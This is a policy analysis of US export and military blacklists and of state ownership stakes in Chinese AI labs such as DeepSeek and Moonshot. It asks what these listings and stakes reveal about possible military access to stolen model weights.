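In June 2026 Reuters reported that the committee had approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, along with the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, and that Commerce had not published the decisions. The article, which The Straits Times ran as *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), cited people familiar with the matter. At least 75 of the companies worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. One source said others had supplied Russian drones that came down in Poland, and another described dozens of firms that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

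Several sources said the delay was because Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer Reuters' questions about the pause. A trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the pause the longest in more than a decade.

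Nobody has published the committee's grounds for approving DeepSeek for the list. A State Department official had accused the company of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of using shell companies to get American chips, and either charge might have been enough. The committee evidently thought DeepSeek met the standard for listing, but the company is still not on the list.

Commerce listed AI developers as recently as March 2025, when it added about 80 organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that develops large models. The stated reason was again support for China's military modernisation, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. Commerce left out DeepSeek, which was already famous. Had the committee approved DeepSeek's listing earlier, or had Commerce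 moved faster, the public record might now include a statement about DeepSeek much like the one about Zhipu, even though DeepSeek's actual relations with the military would be the same.

### The listing of an Alibaba subsidiary

Commerce resumed blacklisting on 23 November 2026, after a pause of about thirteen months, and listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Its main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The seven also included Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. As of early December, BIS had published no further additions.

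Apex, a Megaspeed customer, paid the company up to nearly $474 million in advance in June 2024, according to Singapore company filings cited in Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. A person close to Alibaba said the money was for renting computing power. A Megaspeed subsidiary pledged assets to Apex as security. A source told Reuters such prepayments were common in the industry. Washington had for years allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power they could not have bought.

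BIS therefore needed another ground, and cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba called the listing erroneous "because Apex has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". Both statements could be true, since a company can pose a risk of doing something it has never done. Global Times, a newspaper under the Chinese Communist Party, noted that the rule contained no specific violation by Apex and quoted an industry analyst, Ma Jihua, who complained of "presumed risks rather than proven violations". Ma's description is accurate, but the standard has long allowed officials to list companies on risk alone.

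Politics had much to do with the timing. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce listed Megaspeed only after a scandal over an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, an allegation that Beijing calls groundless. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly complained on 13 November that Commerce had still not listed the company. Commerce listed it ten days later.

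The new entries, like Zhipu's, lack a marking called Footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, therefore thought that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, which are made mostly in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing turns an uncertain licence application into a probable refusal.

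The stated ground for listing Apex does not concern the PLA or Chinese state control of Alibaba, though the Pentagon has made a military accusation against Alibaba on a different list. The Entity List includes Zhipu for its research and Apex for the risk of chip smuggling, and until January 2025 it included an Indian nuclear research centre. A company's presence on the list is therefore informative only when read with the reason given in the rule.

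### Reading the list as evidence

The committee judges whether a company's activities are contrary to American interests, and an adverse judgment limits exports to that company. It judged that Zhipu's research helps China's armed forces. This finding deserves some weight because several departments, including the Pentagon, took part and may have seen evidence that is not public. If a stolen model reached Zhipu, the listing would be a reason to think it more likely that the PLA would benefit.

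The listing would be a poor reason to think that the state had ordered a theft, because the committee did not have to consider how Zhipu gets its technology, and the published reason does not mention theft. At most, a lab that works closely with the armed forces might be somewhat more likely to receive what state hackers steal.

The allegations of copying came twenty months after the listing, in September 2026, when Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to Zhipu, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers. Of the six companies that US agencies accused that month, Zhipu was the only one on the Entity List, so the list would have been a poor guide to which companies would be accused of copying American models.

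Export controls also do little to stop theft. They require American suppliers to apply for a licence, which a hacker copying model weights would not do. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a specific control on exports of advanced model weights as part of a wider rule on AI exports, but its successor declined to enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Even if enforced, the control would have defined which transfers were illegal without identifying who had arranged them.

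Absence from the list is even weaker evidence. A company may be missing because the committee examined it and found nothing, because nobody proposed it, or because Commerce shelved an approved listing. Outsiders normally cannot tell which, and they know the answer for DeepSeek only because people involved talked to Reuters. Commerce added nobody for most of the period since October 2025, so the absence of Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun from the list during those months is almost no evidence about their relations with the PLA.

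## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's blacklist but not the Pentagon's. Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, usually called the 1260H list. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on it. The label's legal meaning is much wider than its name suggests, though many people would take a stolen model turning up at one of these companies to mean that the Chinese military now had it. In August 2026 American judges also found serious faults in how the Pentagon had applied the label.

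### What the label covers

Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the current definition of a Chinese military company in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case brought by a Chinese drug-services company. To be listed, a company must provide commercial services or manufacture, produce or export something, and it must operate in the United States, directly or indirectly. It must also meet at least one of two further conditions.

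The first concerns links with certain Chinese bodies. One of them must directly or indirectly own or control the company, or the company must be "affiliated with" one of them or act as its agent. These bodies include the PLA, the police, the Ministry of State Security and SASTIND, the agency that coordinates weapons research. But they also include SASAC, the commission that supervises the central government's state-owned enterprises, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which runs industrial policy and regulates telecoms and internet companies.

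The second condition is that the company is a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defence industry. A company can qualify by knowingly receiving state help through the military's industrial planning apparatus, being affiliated with MIIT, or being based in a military-civil fusion zone. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of Defense issues updated Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* also lists companies that hold military production licences or advertise on military procurement platforms, and any others the defence secretary deems appropriate.

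The original version was narrower. Lawfare read its wording to mean that Congress was particularly concerned about the Chinese military, not the Chinese state broadly. In December 2024 Congress added affiliation to the first condition and named more Chinese bodies in the law. The law now defines "affiliated with" as "in close formal or informal association" and requires a published justification for each company.

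The definition is broad enough to include NIO, a maker of electric cars. According to the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), which contains the Pentagon's June 2026 list, NIO is affiliated with SASAC, and it is a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with MIIT. The entry mentions no military customer or product. Any large Chinese carmaker deals with MIIT, which runs industrial policy, and the Pentagon decides when such dealings count as a close association.

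Some entries describe much closer ties. SASAC directly owns and controls AVIC, the state aircraft manufacturer. The shipping group COSCO "officially acts on behalf of the PLA". Geosun has a military production licence. But the Pentagon's published reasons mention the PLA for only five of the 17 parent companies it added in June.

### Why a company must operate in the United States

The list began as a way to "name and shame" companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese* (2026), and Congress has since attached penalties. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with a listed company. From June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include a listed company's products, with an exception for components. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026)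 adds that since January 2026 contractors have needed a waiver to use a listed company's AI in their Pentagon work.

These rules mostly restrict what the American government buys and whom it pays, and they do not stop a listed company from trading with other Americans. Covering only companies that operate in the United States makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the list a poor guide to who has military ties. In June the Pentagon removed ten companies because it had determined that they did not operate in the United States. One was CNOOC China, part of a state oil group that the Pentagon still lists as directly owned and controlled by SASAC.

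An AI lab that worked only for the PLA and did no business in America would therefore fall outside the list. The notice does not define operating "indirectly", so a lab whose chatbot Americans can use over the internet might or might not qualify.

### Which AI companies are on it

The Pentagon added Tencent to its list in January 2025 without publishing a reason. On 7 October 2025 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote to the armed services committees of Congress that Alibaba and Baidu also belonged on it. A new version naming both companies appeared on 13 February 2026, but the Pentagon had the Federal Register take it down about an hour later and gave no explanation. It published a substantially similar list on 8 June, a few weeks after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. That list had 188 names, up from roughly 130, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon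 labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding* (2026). As with DeepSeek and the Entity List, officials had reached their judgment long before the public could see it.

Alibaba's entry closely resembles NIO's. It describes the company as "indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and as a contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT. The entries for Baidu and SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition, use exactly the same words as Alibaba's. Tencent's entry says only that the company is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". That is at least a claim about the military, but the notice does not describe the affiliation.

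The companies rejected the label, and Baidu called it "entirely baseless". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party treated the list as a finding about military support. It argued that American companies doing business with listed firms were "enabling China's military ascendance".

DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu and ByteDance are not on the list. In December 2025 nine Republican committee and subcommittee chairmen asked the Pentagon to add 19 companies (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek was the only developer of large AI models among them. The chairmen cited the State Department official's allegation that DeepSeek supports the military, and its use by Chinese police. In June the Pentagon added five of the 19, including the robot maker Unitree, but not DeepSeek. It has not explained why it left DeepSeek out. It may have thought that the evidence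 was too weak, that DeepSeek's presence in the United States was too small, or that the timing was bad for relations with Beijing.

In September 2026, US agencies accused six companies of copying American models. Only Alibaba was on the 1260H list, so this list would have predicted the accusations no better than the Entity List. Four of the six companies were on neither list.

### Xiaomi's victory under an older law

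Congress first asked for a list of "Communist Chinese military companies" in 1998. In January 2021 the Pentagon used that law to designate Xiaomi, which makes phones and household electronics. Xiaomi sued, and the federal court in Washington set the designation aside the same year. According to Moolenaar and colleagues, the court found that the record did not adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi.

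The chairmen asked the Pentagon to list Xiaomi again under the newer law, citing evidence that mostly came from after the ruling. For example, a Xiaomi researcher had written a medical paper with staff of the PLA General Hospital, and Xiaomi was funding young academics at more than 20 universities, some of which were closely linked to the defence industry. The June list does not include Xiaomi.

### Three rulings in August 2026

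For several years the Pentagon did better in court with the 1260H list. In 2025 a district judge upheld its listings of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones. Judges defer heavily to officials on national security. They ask whether the record contains evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate, so they can uphold a finding they would not have made themselves. In June 2026 the law firm WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had been successful in defending its listings. Between 7 and 18 August, however, the Pentagon lost three rulings at least in part.

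The first was WuXi AppTec's. The Pentagon had justified listing the company in one sentence, which claimed that SASAC indirectly owned it and that it was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND and the PLA. The report the department produced in court to support these claims was dated 29 May, more than three months after the sentence first appeared in the withdrawn February list.

Officials misread sources showing that WuXi shares made up 5.32% of an AVIC investment fund, and believed that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about $200,000 of its stock, or 0.001% of the company, bought on the open market. Judge Boasberg called the department's conclusion "flat-out wrong". Moolenaar and colleagues had cited the same fund's investment as a sign of WuXi's military links. A publicly traded company cannot choose who buys its shares, so such a small holding would be poor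 evidence of a tie even if officials had reported it correctly.

The Pentagon based its two claims of affiliation on a Chinese government table of drug trial approvals. Pentagon officials wrote that WuXi had received approval to conduct studies with universities under SASTIND's supervision, and in one case with the PLA General Hospital. But the table lists WuXi or a subsidiary only as a third-party laboratory. The applicants were mostly global drug companies, and the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk had applied for the trial at the PLA hospital. The table also names the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a hospital of one of the universities. The judge wrote that, by the Pentagon's reasoning, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

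In a preliminary ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the Pentagon not to enforce the designation while the case continues. Boasberg did not find that WuXi was harmless, and he left the Pentagon free to list the company again with an accurate justification. He also noted that the Pentagon had not pointed to any classified intelligence that might fill the gaps in its justification.

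DJI's appeal had a more mixed result a week later. The Pentagon had argued that DJI was knowingly receiving help through China's military planning apparatus because the country's main planning agency had recognised it as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". The evidence that DJI received anything was a news article reporting that such centres get tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 15 million yuan. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits did not prove it had received them. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the appeals court in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, thought the Pentagon's inference reasonable.

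The article also said that DJI was one of 1,636 such centres. DJI said that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status, and asked why they were not on the list. The court replied that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before it lists one. That is sensible law, but it means a finding of state assistance can be legally sound and still show little about how the company differs from hundreds of others.

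The court did reject the lower judge's basis for upholding another finding, that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out all of its explanation except the heading, so the lower judge had pieced together a rationale from other parts of the report and the government's briefs. Garcia sent the question back because a court may judge an agency's decision only on the agency's own grounds. The lower court can now read the classified explanation, which may be strong. Meanwhile, DJI is on the June 2026 list with new reasons, including a direct affiliation with the People's Armed Police.

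Four days after the DJI ruling, the same court decided Hesai's appeal on procedure alone. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD*, held that the Pentagon must notify a company before listing it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The Pentagon had argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties, for instance by spinning off assets. The court saw no sign of that risk with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. DJI had lost on the same issue because its sales contradicted its claim that the label had largely shut it out of its business. Hesai succeeded by arguing that the label automatically disqualified it from government contracts.

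The court left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the process, and it did not consider whether the evidence was adequate. So none of the three rulings cleared a company of military ties. They do show that a listing can survive on a weak inference, and that at least one listing relied on evidence that officials had misread.

### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba sued in San Jose, California, on 23 June 2026, arguing that the listing was unsupported, that the law was unconstitutionally vague and that the Pentagon had denied it due process. According to Stempel and Chiacu (2026), its complaint states that "Alibaba is governed by an independent board, none of whom has any military affiliation". The company says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, not for defence or intelligence.

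These denials only partly answer the Pentagon's case. The published reasons concern SASAC and MIIT, so a board without military connections does not refute them. Even if those reasons are true, they do not show that Alibaba works with the PLA.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the PLA with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation. If proven, it would matter far more than an association with an industry ministry, but the June notice does not mention it. The Pentagon may be relying on intelligence it cannot publish, and the law lets it show classified evidence to a judge in private. It may also have chosen the grounds that were easiest to defend.

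So far the judge, Eumi Lee, has ruled only on lobbying. Another law bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies that employ lobbyists who also work for a listed Chinese company. When the Pentagon began enforcing it at the end of June, five lobbying firms dropped Alibaba and four dropped Tencent, according to The Next Web's *Judge grants Alibaba a reprieve from the lobbying ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) records that the two sides agreed in July to suspend the rule for Alibaba while the judge considered it.

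On 26 October the judge granted an injunction against the lobbying ban, so the government may not refuse contracts to companies because they share lobbyists with Alibaba. The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reports that she did not rule on the listing, so Alibaba is still officially a Chinese military company. She does not have to follow the August rulings, since the Washington appeals court has no authority over courts in California, but Alibaba can cite them. They could help Alibaba get the designation overturned, as Xiaomi did, but that would not settle what Alibaba does for the PLA.

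### If stolen weights reached a listed company

If the weights of a stolen American model turned up on Alibaba's servers, an investigator could learn from Alibaba's listing that the Pentagon considers the company close to the ministry that regulates its industry and, indirectly, to the commission that supervises state enterprises. But most of the large Chinese technology companies that might receive a model probably have some association with that ministry, so the listing would hardly change the odds that the PLA would get the stolen model.

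Tencent's entry deserves more weight because it concerns the PLA. If the evidence behind it is sound, a model that reached Tencent would be more likely to reach the armed forces. But the Pentagon also described WuXi as "indirectly affiliated with" the PLA, based on one laboratory role in a Danish company's drug trial. The evidence on Tencent may be much better, but the entry doesn't show whether it is.

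Neither entry is better than Zhipu's blacklisting as evidence of who ordered the theft. The clause in the definition that comes closest to state direction covers companies that act as agents of the PLA or another state body, though even an agent may steal without being told to. The Pentagon applied that clause to COSCO, but not to Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or SenseTime.

The Pentagon's files behind the listings are more useful than the sentences it publishes about each company. The public learned how weak the case against WuXi was only because the company sued and the department had to produce its report. The Pentagon handed over its record on Alibaba on 30 July. If it follows the Hesai ruling, it will also show companies its unclassified evidence before listing them, and some will probably dispute that evidence in public.

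## State money and ownership in Chinese AI developers

Company records give percentages and often name the shareholder, so they are more precise than the Pentagon's language about affiliation. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by a firm that sells data on Chinese companies, traced 0.28% of DeepSeek's main Chinese company and 18.1% of Moonshot's to government bodies as of 6 August 2026. The state does not necessarily have more control over Moonshot, because no government body is among Moonshot's direct shareholders, while DeepSeek's one state investor reportedly has voting rights that Tencent lacks, even though Tencent invested ten times as much.

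### DeepSeek's first outside investors

Until 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the lab from his hedge fund and refused outside money. In April he put in more of his own capital ahead of a funding round. That left him with 84.29% of the economic interest and all the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

In May it looked as if the state would become a major shareholder in DeepSeek. TNW's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reported talks for the state's main semiconductor fund to lead the round, and Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, wrote as though the government had already paid. But when the round closed in mid-June, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker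 CATL about 5 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the state contributed about 980 million yuan, or 2%, through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The national fund had also considered leading the round, according to people familiar with the deal who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, whose account appears in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

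Under the deal's unusual terms, Tencent, CATL and the other commercial investors had to pay into a limited partnership that Liang manages, so they share the profits while he makes the decisions and casts any votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years. The national fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, kept its votes and may sell when it likes. The Information first reported this structure, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not verify the terms, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. The fund's votes are therefore less certain than its stake, which is documented.

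### Checking the size of the stake

Press reports rounded the fund's payment to 1 billion yuan, about $148 million at the time. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* gives a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion after the round:

- $148 million ÷ $52 billion = 0.28%
- $148 million ÷ $59 billion = 0.25%

The stake is under 0.3% across the range, which comes from two valuations, about 350 billion and 400 billion yuan. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek完成約510億A輪融資，投資方包括國家AI產業基金和騰訊等* (2026) took the higher valuation from a company-data service.

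There is better evidence for the lower figure. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker listed on a Chinese stock exchange, had to disclose in a July filing that a fund it had invested in had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* gives the implied value of the whole company as 350.88 billion yuan. (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) At that price, the reported payment of 980 million yuan buys 0.279%, which matches the 0.28% that WireScreen calculated from company filings.

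### The second round

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second funding round, twice as much as in its first, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. The round reached the company register in November. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in June, and about 19% of the two rounds together, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information. The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks.

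None of these investors owns DeepSeek shares directly. Thirty-one investors joined a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. Its general partner is a company that Liang controls, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, and the investors again have no votes. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts China Mobile's share of the partnership's capital at about 7.7%, which makes its indirect share of DeepSeek about 1.3%.

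The state's 27% of the new money is about 28 billion yuan, or 4.6% of a company worth 615.5 billion yuan. Including what remains of the June stake, state investors now have an economic interest of nearly 5%. This counts all money from state-owned companies as the state's, although some of these companies also have private shareholders.

The national fund also invested about another 1 billion yuan, probably by buying a stake directly again. The register shows that DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal amount that determines each owner's share, rose by about 3.47 million yuan. Hangzhou Chengyan's holding accounts for about 3.44 million of that. The rest is 0.16% of the company, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy at the new valuation. A direct purchase would bring the fund's stake to about 0.39%. If the reported terms are right, Liang controls the remaining votes, although his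 economic share has fallen to about 67%.

State investors could not dictate these terms. According to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, some stayed out because they would not join a partnership under Liang, while those that took part had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information about the company. This suggests that the national fund's special treatment may only reflect state investors' dislike of putting public money into a vehicle that a private founder controls, whether or not they intend to steer the company.

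### Moonshot and the meaning of 18.1%

A look-through stake is the share of a company that an investor holds through the funds and partnerships in between. Anhui Korrun's stake in DeepSeek is a simple example. Korrun put 40 million yuan into the 2.9 billion yuan fund, about 1.38% of the money, and the fund owns 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives Korrun 0.0114% of DeepSeek.

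WireScreen also traced the ownership of Moonshot's Beijing company. None of its thirteen direct shareholders is a government body. They include its founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8%, Tencent's investment vehicle, and various funds and partnerships. Behind them WireScreen found more than thirty ultimate owners, eighteen of them government bodies. The largest of these was the National Council for Social Security Fund, which runs the national pension reserve, with 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7%, SASAC 1.3% and the city government of Yangzhou 1%. Most of the others had well under 1% each.

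The same company can therefore have several state percentages, depending on what one counts.

| What counts as the state's share | Share of Moonshot's Beijing company |
|---|---|
| Government bodies that hold shares directly | 0% |
| Government bodies after following every fund to its owners | 18.1% |
| The same, without the national pension reserve | 10.7% |
| Government bodies plus state-linked insurers | 19.9% |

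Separately from the 18.1%, WireScreen records 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for guidance funds, which are government funds meant to attract private money into favoured industries. Adding everything, including insurers, would give 28%, but could count some shares twice, once for a fund and again for the city that financed it.

Multiplying stakes along an ownership chain also does not measure influence. If a city finance bureau supplies 60% of a fund's money and the fund owns 10% of a lab, the bureau's look-through stake is 6%. But the city controls the votes on all 10% if it also owns the firm that manages the fund, and may control none of them if a private firm does. WireScreen makes a similar distinction, and warns that votes, board seats and nominee arrangements can all separate ownership from control.

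Chinese records also cover only the operating company in China. Most of these start-ups began with a parent company abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, and venture investors hold their shares in that parent. Moonshot had not published the ownership of its parent, so the state's share of the whole group may be quite different from 18.1%.

State investment in Moonshot is still growing. In May, Cheng (2026) reported in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* that the company's new shareholders included a Beijing AI fund, a fund under the Shanghai state investor Guosheng, and China Mobile. The venture arm of Meituan, a private food-delivery company, was the lead investor. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, and presented the investments as a national effort towards technological self-sufficiency.

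### Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun

Zhipu published a prospectus before its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, so its ownership figures don't rely on analysts' estimates. WireScreen reports from these figures that government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua University held 3.5%, or 8.4% in total counting Tsinghua, a state university, as part of the state. The founding group, eight shareholders who have agreed to act together, holds 30.2%, which gives it more power than any state investor. Several of Zhipu's state backers are local. In March 2025 alone, Reuters reported investments by state-owned firms from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

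MiniMax shows that a shareholder's percentage of the equity may be a poor measure of control. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1% of the votes when the company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, because some of his shares carry ten votes each. After a sale of new shares in July, he held 22.7% of the equity. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 12.52% at the listing, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* wrongly called Alibaba, Tencent and two other investors its controlling shareholders. WireScreen gives no figure for government bodies' holdings in MiniMax. Alibaba's shares could still count as a state tie if one accepts the Pentagon's description of Alibaba as indirectly affiliated with SASAC.

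There are no useful figures yet for the state's share of StepFun. State investors from Shanghai, including Pudong Venture Capital, joined its January 2026 funding round along with China Life. But WireScreen's copy of the shareholder register shows the founder with 99% of the Chinese company. That register predates April, when StepFun converted to a joint-stock company and dismantled its foreign holding structure. Outside investors may have held their shares through the foreign parent company, or StepFun may have filed the register before they invested. StepFun's new register, or its prospectus if it lists in Hong Kong, should show their stakes.

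### Golden shares

A golden share is a tiny stake with special rights, such as a veto or the power to appoint a director. In April 2021 a state company, whose backers include a fund under China's internet regulator, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a similar company had bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou that is involved in online media. Both investments are in businesses whose content the regulator already supervises. TikTok says the stake in ByteDance's subsidiary does not affect ByteDance's operations outside China.

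If a stolen model reached one of these groups, a director would be well placed to find out and tell officials. But a seat on the board of a video subsidiary does not automatically let a director see the work of an AI team at another company in the group. There is also no public evidence that either stake was used to obtain AI technology.

The national fund owns less than 1% of DeepSeek. The reports mention votes, direct ownership and freedom to sell, but not the veto that a golden share can carry. A subheading in ciw.news refers to an outside "seat", but the article describes only voting rights. If these are ordinary votes, Liang can outvote the fund on everything. The fund might gain more from being a direct shareholder. Under China's Company Law, any shareholder in a limited liability company, however small, may read the board's resolutions and financial reports and ask to inspect the accounting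 books. An investor in Liang's partnership does not have that right at DeepSeek. The accounts might show that DeepSeek had paid a broker or a hacking company, but they would not contain a model's weights.

DeepSeek's articles of association might contain special rights that nobody has reported. If DeepSeek goes ahead with its planned listing in Shanghai, its prospectus should describe any such rights.

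### How much ownership reveals about control

The law professors Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that a Chinese company's formal ownership reveals little about its independence from the state. They found that large private companies often shared features associated with state ownership, such as market dominance, subsidies, closeness to officials and carrying out government policy. At 95 of the 100 largest private companies, the founder or controller was or had been a member of a party-state body such as a people's congress. They also thought the state had less control over its own companies than outsiders assumed.

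On this view, DeepSeek's 0.28% and Moonshot's 18.1% would not be evidence of how independent either company is. Events in 2026 fit the argument fairly well. In late April, according to Lazarus, China's main planning agency privately told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without the government's permission. Deciding who may buy shares in a company gives a government considerable power over it, even if the government owns no shares itself. But restricting foreign investment is still very different from ordering a company to steal a model.

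The contrary view is that state investment itself gives the government influence. The best evidence is an experiment in *Investing with the Government* (2024), by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu. They asked firms that manage Chinese venture capital and private equity funds to rate randomly varied profiles of possible investors. The firms had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers would use the ratings to match them with real investors. On average, the firms preferred investors without government ties. This preference was strongest among the best-performing firms and absent among government-owned firms. Further questions suggested that the main reason was political interference in decisions.

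Private managers' avoidance of state money suggests that it differs from other money. But the experiment studied firms that run funds, not the AI labs those funds invest in. A city that presses a fund to back local companies may have no contact with a lab's engineers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who chooses investments than about who runs the companies afterwards.

Investors without votes can also have influence. DeepSeek's backers have pressed it to find more ways to charge users, the Journal's sources said, while Liang told them that research came before short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. Liang could resist because more investors wanted to join than he needed. A lab running out of money or chips would find it harder to resist.

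Milhaupt and Zheng's position and the influence view are more compatible than they seem, because the state can have power over every large Chinese company and still gain more from a particular investment. That additional power would come from the terms of the investment and the lab's dependence on the investor, which a shareholding percentage doesn't show. An investigator would learn more from finding a clause that requires state approval for major decisions than from finding twenty more government bodies behind a venture fund.

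### Why the state invests

A government body can own part of a lab without wanting to control it. The largest state holder behind Moonshot is a pension reserve, which invests to earn returns for future retirees. American public pension funds also invest in venture funds, and they are not generally thought to direct the start-ups in those funds. Shenzhen's and Yangzhou's stakes in a Beijing company may well come from similar investments in funds.

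Cities also invest to attract employers and tax revenue. When Zhipu listed in Hong Kong, the Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented the listing as a success for the city. Such investment gives a lab reasons to stay on good terms with local officials and perhaps to open a local office. It may also make cities compete with one another, which makes it unlikely that they are all carrying out one plan.

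China's national strategy also has a great deal of money behind it. In March 2025 officials announced a state venture capital fund that they expect to bring in $138 billion for technologies including AI, according to Nover, in *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. The national AI fund that invested in DeepSeek has 60 billion yuan. It aims to build up the industry, and the government has an interest in which hardware labs use because it wants to replace American chips. Yuan (2025), in *风投业如何助力中国人工智能产业实现更好发展*, an article in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, complains that investment is poorly coordinated, with state and private investors dividing the work badly and money rushing into AI projects and then out again.

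China Mobile's motive is partly commercial, and its involvement may be the most relevant to who receives a stolen model. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that cooperation could put Moonshot's AI agents into telecom services and give Moonshot a steadier supply of computing power. If Moonshot then ran its models in China Mobile's data centres, a copy of the weights would sit on a state company's machines, where the state could get it considerably more easily. That access would come from the hosting contract rather than the shares, and a lab with no state investors could sign the same contract.

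State investment has become too common to distinguish one Chinese AI lab from another. Government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data that Lazarus cites.

### The order of events

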